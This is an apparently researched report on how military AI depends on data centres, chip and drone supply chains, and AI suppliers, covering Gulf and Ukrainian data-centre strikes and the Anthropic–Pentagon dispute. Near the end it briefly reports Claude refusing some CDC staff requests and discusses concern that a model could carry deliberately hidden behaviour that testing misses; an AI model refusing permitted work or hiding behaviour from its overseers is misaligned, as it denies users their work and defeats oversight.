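Zones also have to be close together so that a change in one can reach the others almost instantly. AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of each other, a distance a signal can travel through fibre and back in one millisecond. That spacing is enough to keep a fire, a flood or a failed substation from affecting two zones. But a Shahed drone can fly well over a thousand kilometres, so an enemy with a few dozen of them could target all three zones. The design had not covered war as a common cause of failure across zones. AWS conceded that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

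### What were the buildings for?

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In April the Guard described its targets as "espionage" firms. The suspicion had some basis. Amazon is one of four companies that provide cloud computing to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $9 billion, and AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

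There is no public evidence that the buildings Iran hit hosted American military work, and the Pentagon's rules make it unlikely. Its cloud contractors must keep its data in the United States or on the Pentagon's own premises, unless the appropriate official authorises another location. The Gulf sites were ordinary commercial buildings outside any American base, so storing military data there would have needed that authorisation. Just Security's legal analysts knew of no such authorisation and doubted that the Pentagon would want classified data in such a place.

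The American rule covers only storage, so a force might still rent nearby computers to run a model and get faster answers. Just Security considers this the more likely use, if there was any military use at all. The rule also doesn't bind the armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or Israel, whose use of the sites is equally unknown.

There is no public sign that any loss of computing hurt operations either, and American forces struck thousands of targets over the following weeks. This is weak evidence, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to disclose a failure.

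RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. They suggest that it wanted to scare off investors, hurt America's Gulf partners and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Bombing a data centre could serve these aims even if it held no military servers, and the aims fit the rest of Iran's conduct. By March its list of targets had grown to 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to CSIS, as cited in Small Wars Journal.

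The strikes therefore reveal little about how an American headquarters would cope with losing a data centre it did depend on. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to make up for such a loss in wartime (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

### Kyiv and Kaluga

Russia and Ukraine have since made data centres regular targets. Russian strikes increased in mid-September 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). On 23 September, drones damaged data centres and telecoms sites in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households in the area had internet problems. Utels, a provider whose core equipment was in one of the damaged buildings, reconnected most of its customers in about two hours.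 Pautina, which had several sites hit, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes later that week that had very different results. On 25 September, Russian forces damaged a centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day they hit one belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut down, interrupting several television channels. The public accounts do not compare the damage in detail, but Datagroup's backups were plainly in places the drone had not hit.

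Russia's defence ministry says the centres process and transmit intelligence for Ukraine's forces. It said two of them, New-Telco and United DC, serve Ukraine's defence ministry and security agencies. According to Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026), nobody could verify this, and Ukraine's foreign minister called the targets civilian infrastructure, which people need for air-raid warnings. No public account establishes whether a Ukrainian military system stopped working. Russia claimed another strike on 3 December, on a centre in the Vyshhorod district north of Kyiv, according to Yicai's *俄国防部称打击乌数据中心、无人机工厂及船只* (2026).

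Ukraine has attacked Russian centres as well. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), the drone maker Fire Point said on 9 October that its aircraft had disabled several modules of the largest data centre of Yandex, Russia's main internet company. Fire Point's statement, as reported, gives the Kaluga region site's design capacity as 63 megawatts but mentions no military use. By 14 October, drones had reportedly damaged three Yandex centres and disrupted digital services (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* describes a strike on a state facility that reportedly holds tax databases.

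There is less evidence from Iran. RUSI says that American and Israeli forces have attacked the country's digital infrastructure, both physically and by hacking, but gives no details of any data centre.

### How Ukraine moved its data out of range

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required government data to be stored on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Over the following months, ministries, universities and banks copied their records to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to carry data that would have taken too long to upload. When Russia aimed an early cruise missile at a government data centre, the state could already run its services elsewhere.

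Ukraine treats its main battlefield system the same way. Delta is a live map that shows troops enemy positions, based on drone video, satellite pictures, sensors and soldiers' reports. An AI tool helps to mark vehicles in the video. RUSI notes that Delta runs on public cloud. In 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed the military to keep Delta's cloud components abroad to protect them from missiles and hackers. Russia would have to attack another country, quite possibly a NATO member, to bomb the components kept there.

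The customers who lost data in Bahrain had also rented space from a large cloud company with redundant equipment, but Ukraine had put copies outside the war zone before it needed them. The American storage rule, whatever its original purpose, has a similar effect for the Pentagon because it keeps most military data thousands of kilometres from the Gulf.

Ukraine's arrangement still depends on a working connection, without which a brigade in Donetsk can't use a server in western Europe. The telecoms sites in Kyiv may be attractive targets for Russia partly because it can't reach the data itself. The arrangement also depends on foreign companies and governments that could withdraw their help.

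### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of armed conflict, a building is either a civilian object or a military objective, and forces may attack only military objectives. To be a military objective, a building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but the same rule binds them under customary international law.

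Whether a data centre is a military target depends almost entirely on what its servers are doing now or will do later. A centre that runs a decision-support system or processes intelligence for an army easily meets the first test. A contract between the owner and a defence ministry is not enough, because the particular building must serve the military, so Amazon's work for the Pentagon did not make every Amazon site a target. Having trained a military model before the war does not make a centre a target if it has done nothing for the armed forces since, but running the model every day does.

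An attacker often cannot tell whether a data centre does military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of what runs where, and they can move a customer's work between buildings, so intelligence can quickly go out of date. The prevailing view is that a force must treat the building as civilian when in doubt. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. If Iran did bomb the UAE sites to find out what they were for, it attacked before establishing that they were lawful targets.

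Most hard cases involve a building that both soldiers and civilians use. A data centre might have 1,000 racks of servers, with 50 running targeting software for an army at war and 950 holding bank accounts, shop orders and a hospital's records. The 50 racks would make the building a military objective. The attacker must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. States and lawyers disagree about what to count when comparing the two.

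Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel the view that the whole building is a military objective, so the attacker need not count the loss of the 950 civilian racks as civilian harm. The attacker must still count harm to the technicians inside and the flats next door, and any foreseeable patient deaths caused by the hospital losing its records. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also count damage to the civilian racks, at least those the attacker could identify. In its view, the attacker must also consider narrower methods, such as hacking the army's servers or hitting only the hall that contains them.

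The ICRC's view offers civilians more protection, particularly when the army has a good backup. UNIDIR argues that backups do not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite advantage. But if the army could switch to a backup in another country within minutes, the advantage would be small, and Just Security would weigh that small advantage against the civilian harm. The loss of 950 racks could then easily be excessive on the ICRC's view, while on the American and Israeli view the same strike might be lawful as long as few people were likely to be hurt.

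Mere inconvenience, such as a day without a banking app, carries no weight under either view. Lawyers have not settled whether data counts as an object in its own right, and this gap matters after the Gulf strikes because the loss that could not be repaired was of data.

### The defender's share of the duty

The army that rents the 50 racks has obligations too. A state must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, and putting targeting software beside hospital records exposes the hospital. Just Security sets out three ways to reduce the danger. The army can stay out of shared centres, as South Korea does by keeping defence documents and plans in its own centre. If it needs a company's equipment, it can use separate buildings or Amazon's self-contained modular data centres. If neither is possible, it can avoid centres that hold medical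 or banking data.

The word "feasible" gives states considerable latitude. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation and how protective steps are divided between the state and the company. Israel has argued that commercial clouds offer advanced chips and storage that its government centres cannot match. A commander who refuses to share a building with civilians may therefore have to use a smaller or older AI system.

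Housing military servers in a separate building also makes that building easier to identify and lawful to attack. Much of the purpose is to draw attacks away from civilians, but an army should not expect its own servers to be safer in a dedicated centre.

### Comparing the protections

A measure that saves the data does not necessarily keep a military AI system running.

| Measure | Does it save the data? | Does it keep the AI running? |
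|---|---|---|
| Siting far from the enemy | Usually | Yes, while long-distance links work |
| Dispersal over many sites | If each item has copies at several sites | Yes, if the surviving sites have spare capacity |
| Backups in another region | Yes, except the latest changes | Only if spare computers are ready there |
| Separate military building | No | No; it mainly protects civilians |
| Burial | Often | Only if power, cooling and cables survive |
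| Air defence | Until something gets through | Until something gets through |

Distance from a data centre slows staff work less than it might seem. Bahrain is about 11,000 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia, and light in a fibre needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip. An officer who already waits several seconds for a language model to summarise a report will not notice the extra delay. Software that has to react to a moving missile or steer a drone needs computers nearby because the delay matters for those tasks.

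Remote backups are the cheapest protection for data, but they are rarely fully up to date. Frankfurt is about 4,400 kilometres from Bahrain, so a signal takes at least 44 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a database in Bahrain had to wait for a backup in Frankfurt to confirm every change, each change would take about 40 times as long as with a backup 100 kilometres away. Most operators therefore copy changes a little later. If the copy runs five minutes behind and the system receives 100 position reports a second, a strike erases up to 30,000 reports. That loss is usually tolerable when sensors can send new positions, but an ammunition ledger would need more careful checking.

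A backup of the data also needs computers to run on. The files of even a large AI model fit on a few disks, but the chips that run it may cost millions of dollars and have to be reserved in advance. After a strike, every customer of the damaged region wants replacement capacity at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) notes that standard cloud redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at the same time. A force that must keep working needs reserved servers in a second region and has to practise moving its systems there.

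Spreading computing across more sites reduces the cost of spare capacity. To carry a full load after losing any two sites, an operator with three sites needs each one to be able to do all the work, so it must buy three times the computing it needs. With ten sites, the remaining eight can share the work, and the operator buys only 1.25 times what it needs. But ten small sites cost more to staff and guard than three big ones, and dispersal suits inference better than training, because training a large model works best with all the chips in one place. Dispersal also helps only if the sites are far enough apart that an attacker cannot hit most of them in one raid.

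Burying a data centre would roughly double the construction cost, according to an estimate in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. The article puts an underground concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan block at about $200 million before energy, cooling and servers. The extra cost could be worth paying, because the chips inside a large AI centre can cost billions. But the operator still has to release the chips' heat above ground, so a drone that wrecks the cooling towers could stop a buried centre within minutes, even if the servers are undamaged. The operator would then need to replace pumps and pipes, which is much better than losing the data. The UAE is considering underground centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

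Air defences that shoot down 95% of incoming drones will still let at least one through in 64% of raids by 20 drones, assuming each interception is independent. A drone can do damage without hitting the building, as happened at the Bahrain site. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so defenders need guns and cheaper interceptors to keep up. Batteries placed beside a data centre are also unavailable to defend airfields or cities.

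The UAE has prepared air defences around Stargate UAE, a planned data centre for OpenAI worth about $30 billion, after Iran threatened it with "total and complete destruction", according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. The centre is part of a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually have five gigawatts of computing capacity, nearly 80 times that of Yandex's Kaluga centre. The campus is within reach of the drones that Iran has already used. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that state-backed firms have kept building there during the war.

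## What happens when chips and parts stop arriving?

Data centres and armies that fly AI-guided attack drones both rely on factories abroad, but a cut-off would hurt the armies sooner. A data centre keeps running on the chips it has, though without suppliers it would be slower to expand or replace bombed servers. Most of the drones fly only once, so an army that uses them every day can run short within weeks.

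### From design to server

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers of AI chips, and all four pay other companies to make them. A contract manufacturer prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant then mounts each chip beside stacks of fast memory, so that the chip can quickly read the numbers that make up a large model. The package goes onto a circuit board, which goes into a server.

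Most contract chipmaking happens in Taiwan. TSMC, the island's main chipmaker, held 72.5% of the global contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its 2025 sales were nearly ten times those of Samsung, its closest rival, based on figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Yole Group, a market research firm, says only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can still compete in the most advanced chips. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore stop most of the world's supply of contract-made chips, and Samsung and Intel could not replace it quickly.

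Packaging and memory limited the supply of AI servers in 2025 more than chips did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced chips. A new chip factory in Arizona adds few AI servers if its wafers must wait for packaging in Taiwan. The wait at TSMC's packaging plants is 52 to 78 weeks, according to *TSMC's Monopoly Isn't Chips; It's the Glue Holding AI Together*, published by the investment platform INDmoney. The range is rough because INDmoney is repeating an analyst firm's figure, but TrendForce (2026) also describes a severe packaging shortage and expects it to ease only slightly by 2027.

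TSMC has added $100 billion to an earlier commitment of $165 billion to expand in the United States and plans 12 factories in Arizona, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*. In an industry forecast cited by Tom's Hardware, the United States makes 28% of the more advanced chips in 2032 and Taiwan makes 47%. Taiwan's economy minister, quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026), doubts that American output will ever match TSMC's output in Taiwan.

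In an ordinary shortage, the Pentagon can protect its supply by using the Defense Production Act to make American companies fill its orders first, and those orders are small compared with a cloud company's. The act gives it no such power over a factory in Taiwan, and priority there would help little if ships and aircraft could not leave the island.

### The memory shortage

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the memory for AI servers. They also make most of the memory for phones and laptops, but have moved production towards AI memory, which is more profitable. The market researcher IDC, cited by Android Authority in December 2026, says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall again in 2027.

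The small computer on a drone uses much the same memory chips as a phone, so an army's drones now compete for them with data centres, including the army's own. A defence ministry can outbid a phone maker, so late deliveries and higher prices are more likely than a complete halt. Higher prices do the most harm to cheap attack drones, because an army buys them to have large numbers.

### A data centre without deliveries

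If 5% of a data centre's AI chips fail permanently each year and no replacements arrive, 95% still work after one year, 86% after three and 77% after five. Technicians can take working parts from dead servers and staff can drop less important work, so a commander might not notice the cut-off for a year.

The number of Maven users roughly doubled in eight months of 2026. If the same growth happened after chip deliveries stopped, each user would have about half as much computing power at the end as at the start. Staff would have to wait longer for answers, use smaller models or ration access.

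A destroyed data centre is even harder to replace. With a 52-week wait, chips ordered on the first day of the American air campaign against Iran would have arrived more than ten months after it ended, so a military needs to have spare servers before a short war starts.

### What goes into a drone

The AI module is often the part of a drone that depends least on China. Samsung makes the chip in Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules in South Korea, with an older process that needs no advanced packaging. Most of the other parts are Chinese. In *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026), a dozen Ukrainian manufacturers said their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still come largely from China.

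The small motors in drones need strong sintered magnets. China makes about 90% of the world's supply, according to an American government figure cited in CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Other countries mine rare earths but mostly lack the plants to turn them into magnets. China also refines about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for battery electrodes. CSIS judges that even a modest export control on such materials could disrupt drone assembly within weeks.

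The circuit boards also come mainly from China, which makes roughly half the world's supply. Demand for AI servers is now tightening that market. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* reports that customers are signing multi-year contracts for the base layers that chips sit on.

Thermal cameras, which let a drone find targets at night, may be the hardest part to replace. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, a Ukrainian camera maker, told Kullab that Europe produces about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and that Ukraine needs about four million. The lenses use germanium, which is far cheaper in China. His company designs its own cameras but cannot make them without the few components it imports, which he put at 5 percent.

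American drone makers face the same shortages and produce far fewer drones. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025) found that the largest company on the Pentagon's approved list could make 4,000 drones a month. At that rate, it would take about 21 years to make a million. Ukraine builds around five million small attack drones a year, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The American drones are larger and more capable, so comparing numbers alone understates American production, but a long war would deplete stocks of both kinds.

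### China's export controls

China has repeatedly imposed export controls on these materials and then suspended some of them during trade talks with the United States.

| Chinese measure | Imposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes | December 2024 | In force |
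| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027; sellers still need licences |
| Wider controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium batteries | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| New licensing rules for specified drones and drone parts | November 2026 | In force |

The dates come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban in the second row matters most to military buyers, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that it stayed in force during the truce. A Chinese company may now sell gallium to an American maker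 of phone chips, but not to one that makes military radar. The latest suspensions last only two months, which is too short for a buyer to plan a year's production and gives everyone a reason to hoard.

Export controls can stop factories quickly. China began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, and in May Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of rare-earth magnets.

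Skydio, the largest American drone maker, ran short of batteries after China sanctioned it in October 2024 over sales to Taiwan, where its only customer was the fire service. The company had moved most of its supply chain out of China but still relied on a single battery supplier there. It limited customers to one battery per drone and said it did not expect new suppliers to start delivering until spring 2025.

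In its newest export rules, *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce requires licences for drone engines above 16 kilowatts, and for certain drone radios that transmit at least one watt or let one station control more than ten aircraft. The piston engine in a Shahed attack drone produces about 37 kilowatts. A motor on a small quadcopter draws around one kilowatt at most, well below the engine threshold.

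### Ukraine and Russia shop in the same place

The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data that Kullab cites. But many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China, so nobody knows the true share. Stars and Stripes gives an official estimate of 38% for Chinese dependence, which TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, disputes. The EU has reportedly exempted Ukraine from its procurement rules so that it can buy Chinese drone parts, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

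Ukraine can buy AI modules openly from Western companies. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Auterion, an American-German firm, to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. Russia has to buy AI modules through intermediaries. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it had found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Russian drone that picks its own targets. Distributors sell these modules to hobbyists, universities and robot makers worldwide, which makes a ban on sales to Russia hard to enforce.

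Sanctions have mostly changed where Russia buys its technology. It now gets nearly 90% of its sanctioned technology from China, up from 80% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). That leaves Russia more exposed than Ukraine if China stops selling, though China is much less likely to cut off Russia than Ukraine. China's licensing rules of November 2026 cover some of the engines Russia puts in its Shahed drones. A Ukrainian official thanked China for the rules but said they left out some critical components. Licensing also lets Chinese officials approve one army's orders and delay the other's.

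### How long does a stock last?

The number of weeks a stock lasts is its size divided by the difference between weekly losses and weekly deliveries. If a force has 1,000 AI modules, loses 50 a week and receives 20, its stock shrinks by 30 a week and lasts about 33 weeks. Without deliveries, it lasts 20 weeks.

| Lost each week | Delivered each week | Weeks until none remain | Weeks until 400 remain |
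|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The last column matters because a force is in trouble before its stock runs out. Modules have to be spread over many units, and a brigade with three left cannot plan an attack around them. If the force needs 400 modules to supply every unit, it will fall to that level 12 weeks after deliveries stop, or after six weeks if heavier fighting doubles its losses. Commanders would probably start saving modules even earlier. Halving losses to 25 a week would make the full stock last 40 weeks instead of 20, but the force would have to fly half as many AI-guided attacks.

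Six weeks of deliveries already in transit would add 120 modules, enough for about two and a half more weeks.

The same arithmetic applies to any part the drone cannot fly without. A force with 1,000 modules and 300 thermal cameras can build only 300 night-flying drones, so planners need to run the calculation for the scarcest part. To identify that part, they have to know what is in the drone. CSIS reports that the Pentagon has no view of many critical suppliers below its main contractors. In 2022, according to a journal of the Alexander Hamilton Society, the Pentagon discovered Chinese material in F-35 fighter components and halted deliveries of the aircraft for about a month.

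### Fake and altered chips

Shortages push buyers towards unfamiliar brokers, some of whom sell fakes. A counterfeit chip is usually an old or cheaper one pulled from scrap, cleaned and relabelled. It may work in a bench test and then fail in the cold or after a few hours of vibration. A US Senate inquiry in 2012 found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Around the same time, the US Government Accountability Office bought 16 military-grade parts online and found that none was genuine.

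Inspectors can catch most such fakes. A solvent wipe may reveal that someone has sanded off the original markings, an X-ray shows whether the right chip is inside the package, and tests at extreme temperatures expose worn parts. These checks take time and money but leave the chip usable.

Deliberate alterations are much harder to detect. Someone with access to the design or the factory could add a small circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular signal. The chip would pass ordinary tests, which check that it does what it should but cannot check everything else it might do. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips layer by layer under an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. They found 37 of 40 planted differences. The three they missed were in the chip with the smallest features, and the processors in AI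 servers have far smaller features than that chip.

Such imaging also destroys the chip, so a buyer can only test a sample. If ten chips in a batch of 1,000 are altered, taking apart 50 gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to destroy about 260. If the factory has altered every chip, examining one is enough, provided the inspectors recognise the change.

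Relabelled chips turn up regularly, but no government has publicly confirmed finding a hidden circuit in one of its weapons. A compromised chip could still have worse consequences in an autonomous weapon than in an ordinary one. Wyatt (2023), in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a soldier can notice and correct for a misaligned rifle sight, but an autonomous system has nobody to do that.

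The usual answer is to buy from suppliers whose staff, buildings and records a government has vetted. The Pentagon has accredited chip factories for two decades, but mostly for older kinds of chip. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced ones for defence. Nvidia's leading AI chips still come from TSMC, so a force that accepted only vetted American factories would have to give up the hardware that most large models run on. (A genuine chip can also run a tampered model, which takes other checks to detect.)

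### Buying time

| Measure | Delay before it helps | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | None, once full | Low for magnets and drone modules, very high for AI servers | Parts age and designs change |
| Second supplier | About six months for Skydio's batteries | Up to 60% more per drone if Ukraine stopped buying from China | Both suppliers may use the same raw material |
| Interchangeable parts | Short, if designed in from the start | Engineering, plus retesting the AI with each part | Some version of the part must be available |
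| Domestic production | About three years for most parts at one Ukrainian firm, longer for chips | $265 billion for TSMC's American plans | It may still need imported materials |

Small parts are cheap to stockpile. CSIS puts the magnets in each small motor at 5 to 15 grams. A year's supply for Ukraine, enough for five million drones with four motors each, would weigh 100 to 300 tonnes and cost $10 million to $30 million at an assumed $100 a kilogram. CSIS argues for storing such inputs instead of finished weapons. This makes sense for drones because an attack drone built two years ago may have a radio that the enemy has since learned to jam, while a magnet keeps for decades if it stays dry. The stored magnets would still have to fit the motors that factories are making when the magnets are needed.

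A second supplier costs more because the first was usually the cheapest. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries told Kullab that using only Western parts could make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by about as much. The price rise alone would cut what a fixed budget can buy by about 38%. The rest of the drop in output presumably reflects parts that Western factories cannot make enough of. Planners also have to check where their suppliers buy components, because two motor makers in different countries may buy magnets from the same Chinese plant.

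Parts are harder to swap in an AI-guided drone than in a rifle. A replacement thermal camera produces slightly different images, and a model trained on the old camera's images may recognise fewer targets. Software written for Nvidia's modules needs reworking before it runs on another company's. A force that wants to swap parts during a war should therefore test its model with each approved camera and computer beforehand.

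Domestic production takes longest, but local factories can change a design within days, while a foreign supply chain may need months. Vyriy, a Ukrainian drone maker, relied on China for nearly 90% of its components three years ago and says that 70 to 80% now come from Ukraine. It made this switch during a war that guaranteed its sales. American companies lack such demand in peacetime, and The Cipher Brief doubts that they can supply the Pentagon's drone programme, which was due to bar parts from China and certain other countries from August 2026.

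The stockpile should be large enough to last until the slower measures take effect. If finding a new supplier takes 26 weeks, roughly as long as it took Skydio, a force that loses 50 modules a week needs 1,300 in stock to keep flying at the same rate, plus the 400 it always wants in reserve. At $1,500 each, the 1,700 modules would cost about $2.6 million, less than a single Patriot interceptor.

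## What happens when a supplier withdraws its model or service?

A force can stockpile spare magnets, but it usually rents its AI models and satellite links. The supplier may restrict or end the service because of a dispute, a policy change or a fault in its own network. How much harm this does, and how quickly, depends on what the supplier still controls after delivery.

### What the supplier still controls

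Someone who uses a model over the internet depends on its maker for almost everything. The maker sets the contract terms, forbids certain uses, decides when to update the model, and can suspend accounts. It also owns or rents the servers. A satellite company has similar power because it owns the satellites.

A supplier has much less control over a model that runs on a closed government network. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this works for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security users. Once the Pentagon or one of its main contractors has the model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what users type. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone installs it.

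| Supplier's control | Over the internet | On a closed government network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Remains | Remains |
| Usage rules | Remain, and the company can look for breaches | Remain, but the company cannot see breaches |
| Behaviour learned in training | Remains | Remains until the customer installs another model |
| Updates | The company installs them | The customer tests them and decides |
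| Accounts | The company can suspend them | The customer or its contractor runs them |
| Servers | The company or its cloud provider can switch them off | The customer or its contractor runs them |

In the last two rows, the customer may still depend on the contractor. For Claude, the contractor was Palantir, which hosted the model inside secure military networks.

A model's training can lead it to refuse requests even if the maker does nothing. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem once they heard about it. On a closed network, the maker would learn of such refusals only if the customer reported them.

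### The dispute over Claude

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks in late 2024. For more than a year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

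In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude, its AI model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that people had to "trust your military to do the right thing", as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also objected to a supplier having any veto over its operations.

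On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and expel Claude as a danger, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but allowed up to six months for agencies that needed a phase-out, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

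The bombing of Iran began the day after Trump's order. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Claude in the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Pentagon would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether it was still using the model. But on 17 March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting to move off the Anthropic products used in the Iran campaign would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The campaign lasted 38 days and ended less than a month after his statement, so staff probably had Claude throughout.

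The phase-out overran its deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting and planning system, had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month. The 90% was a rough estimate by the official in charge, and the rest may well have included the hardest systems to move. In October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and that nobody had explained the delay. One possible reason is that some staff were deliberately slow to give Claude up, according to an unnamed Pentagon technologist cited by Fine Day Radio.

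Civilian agencies had moved much faster. An agency can easily turn off a chatbot if it has built little around it. The federal office that buys technology for other agencies suspended Claude from its shared AI service the day Trump issued his order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week.

In this case the customer ended the service, and the supplier had repeatedly offered to help with the change. A supplier that left abruptly or went bankrupt would leave a force far less than six months to make the change.

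### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He had two incidents in mind. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits during an operation. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

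Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of reaching a model on the Pentagon's networks. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic could slip harmful changes into future versions before delivery. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon tests each version and chooses whether to install it. Testing is a good defence against ordinary faults, but a model's inner workings are opaque, so testers could miss behaviour that somebody had hidden on purpose. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

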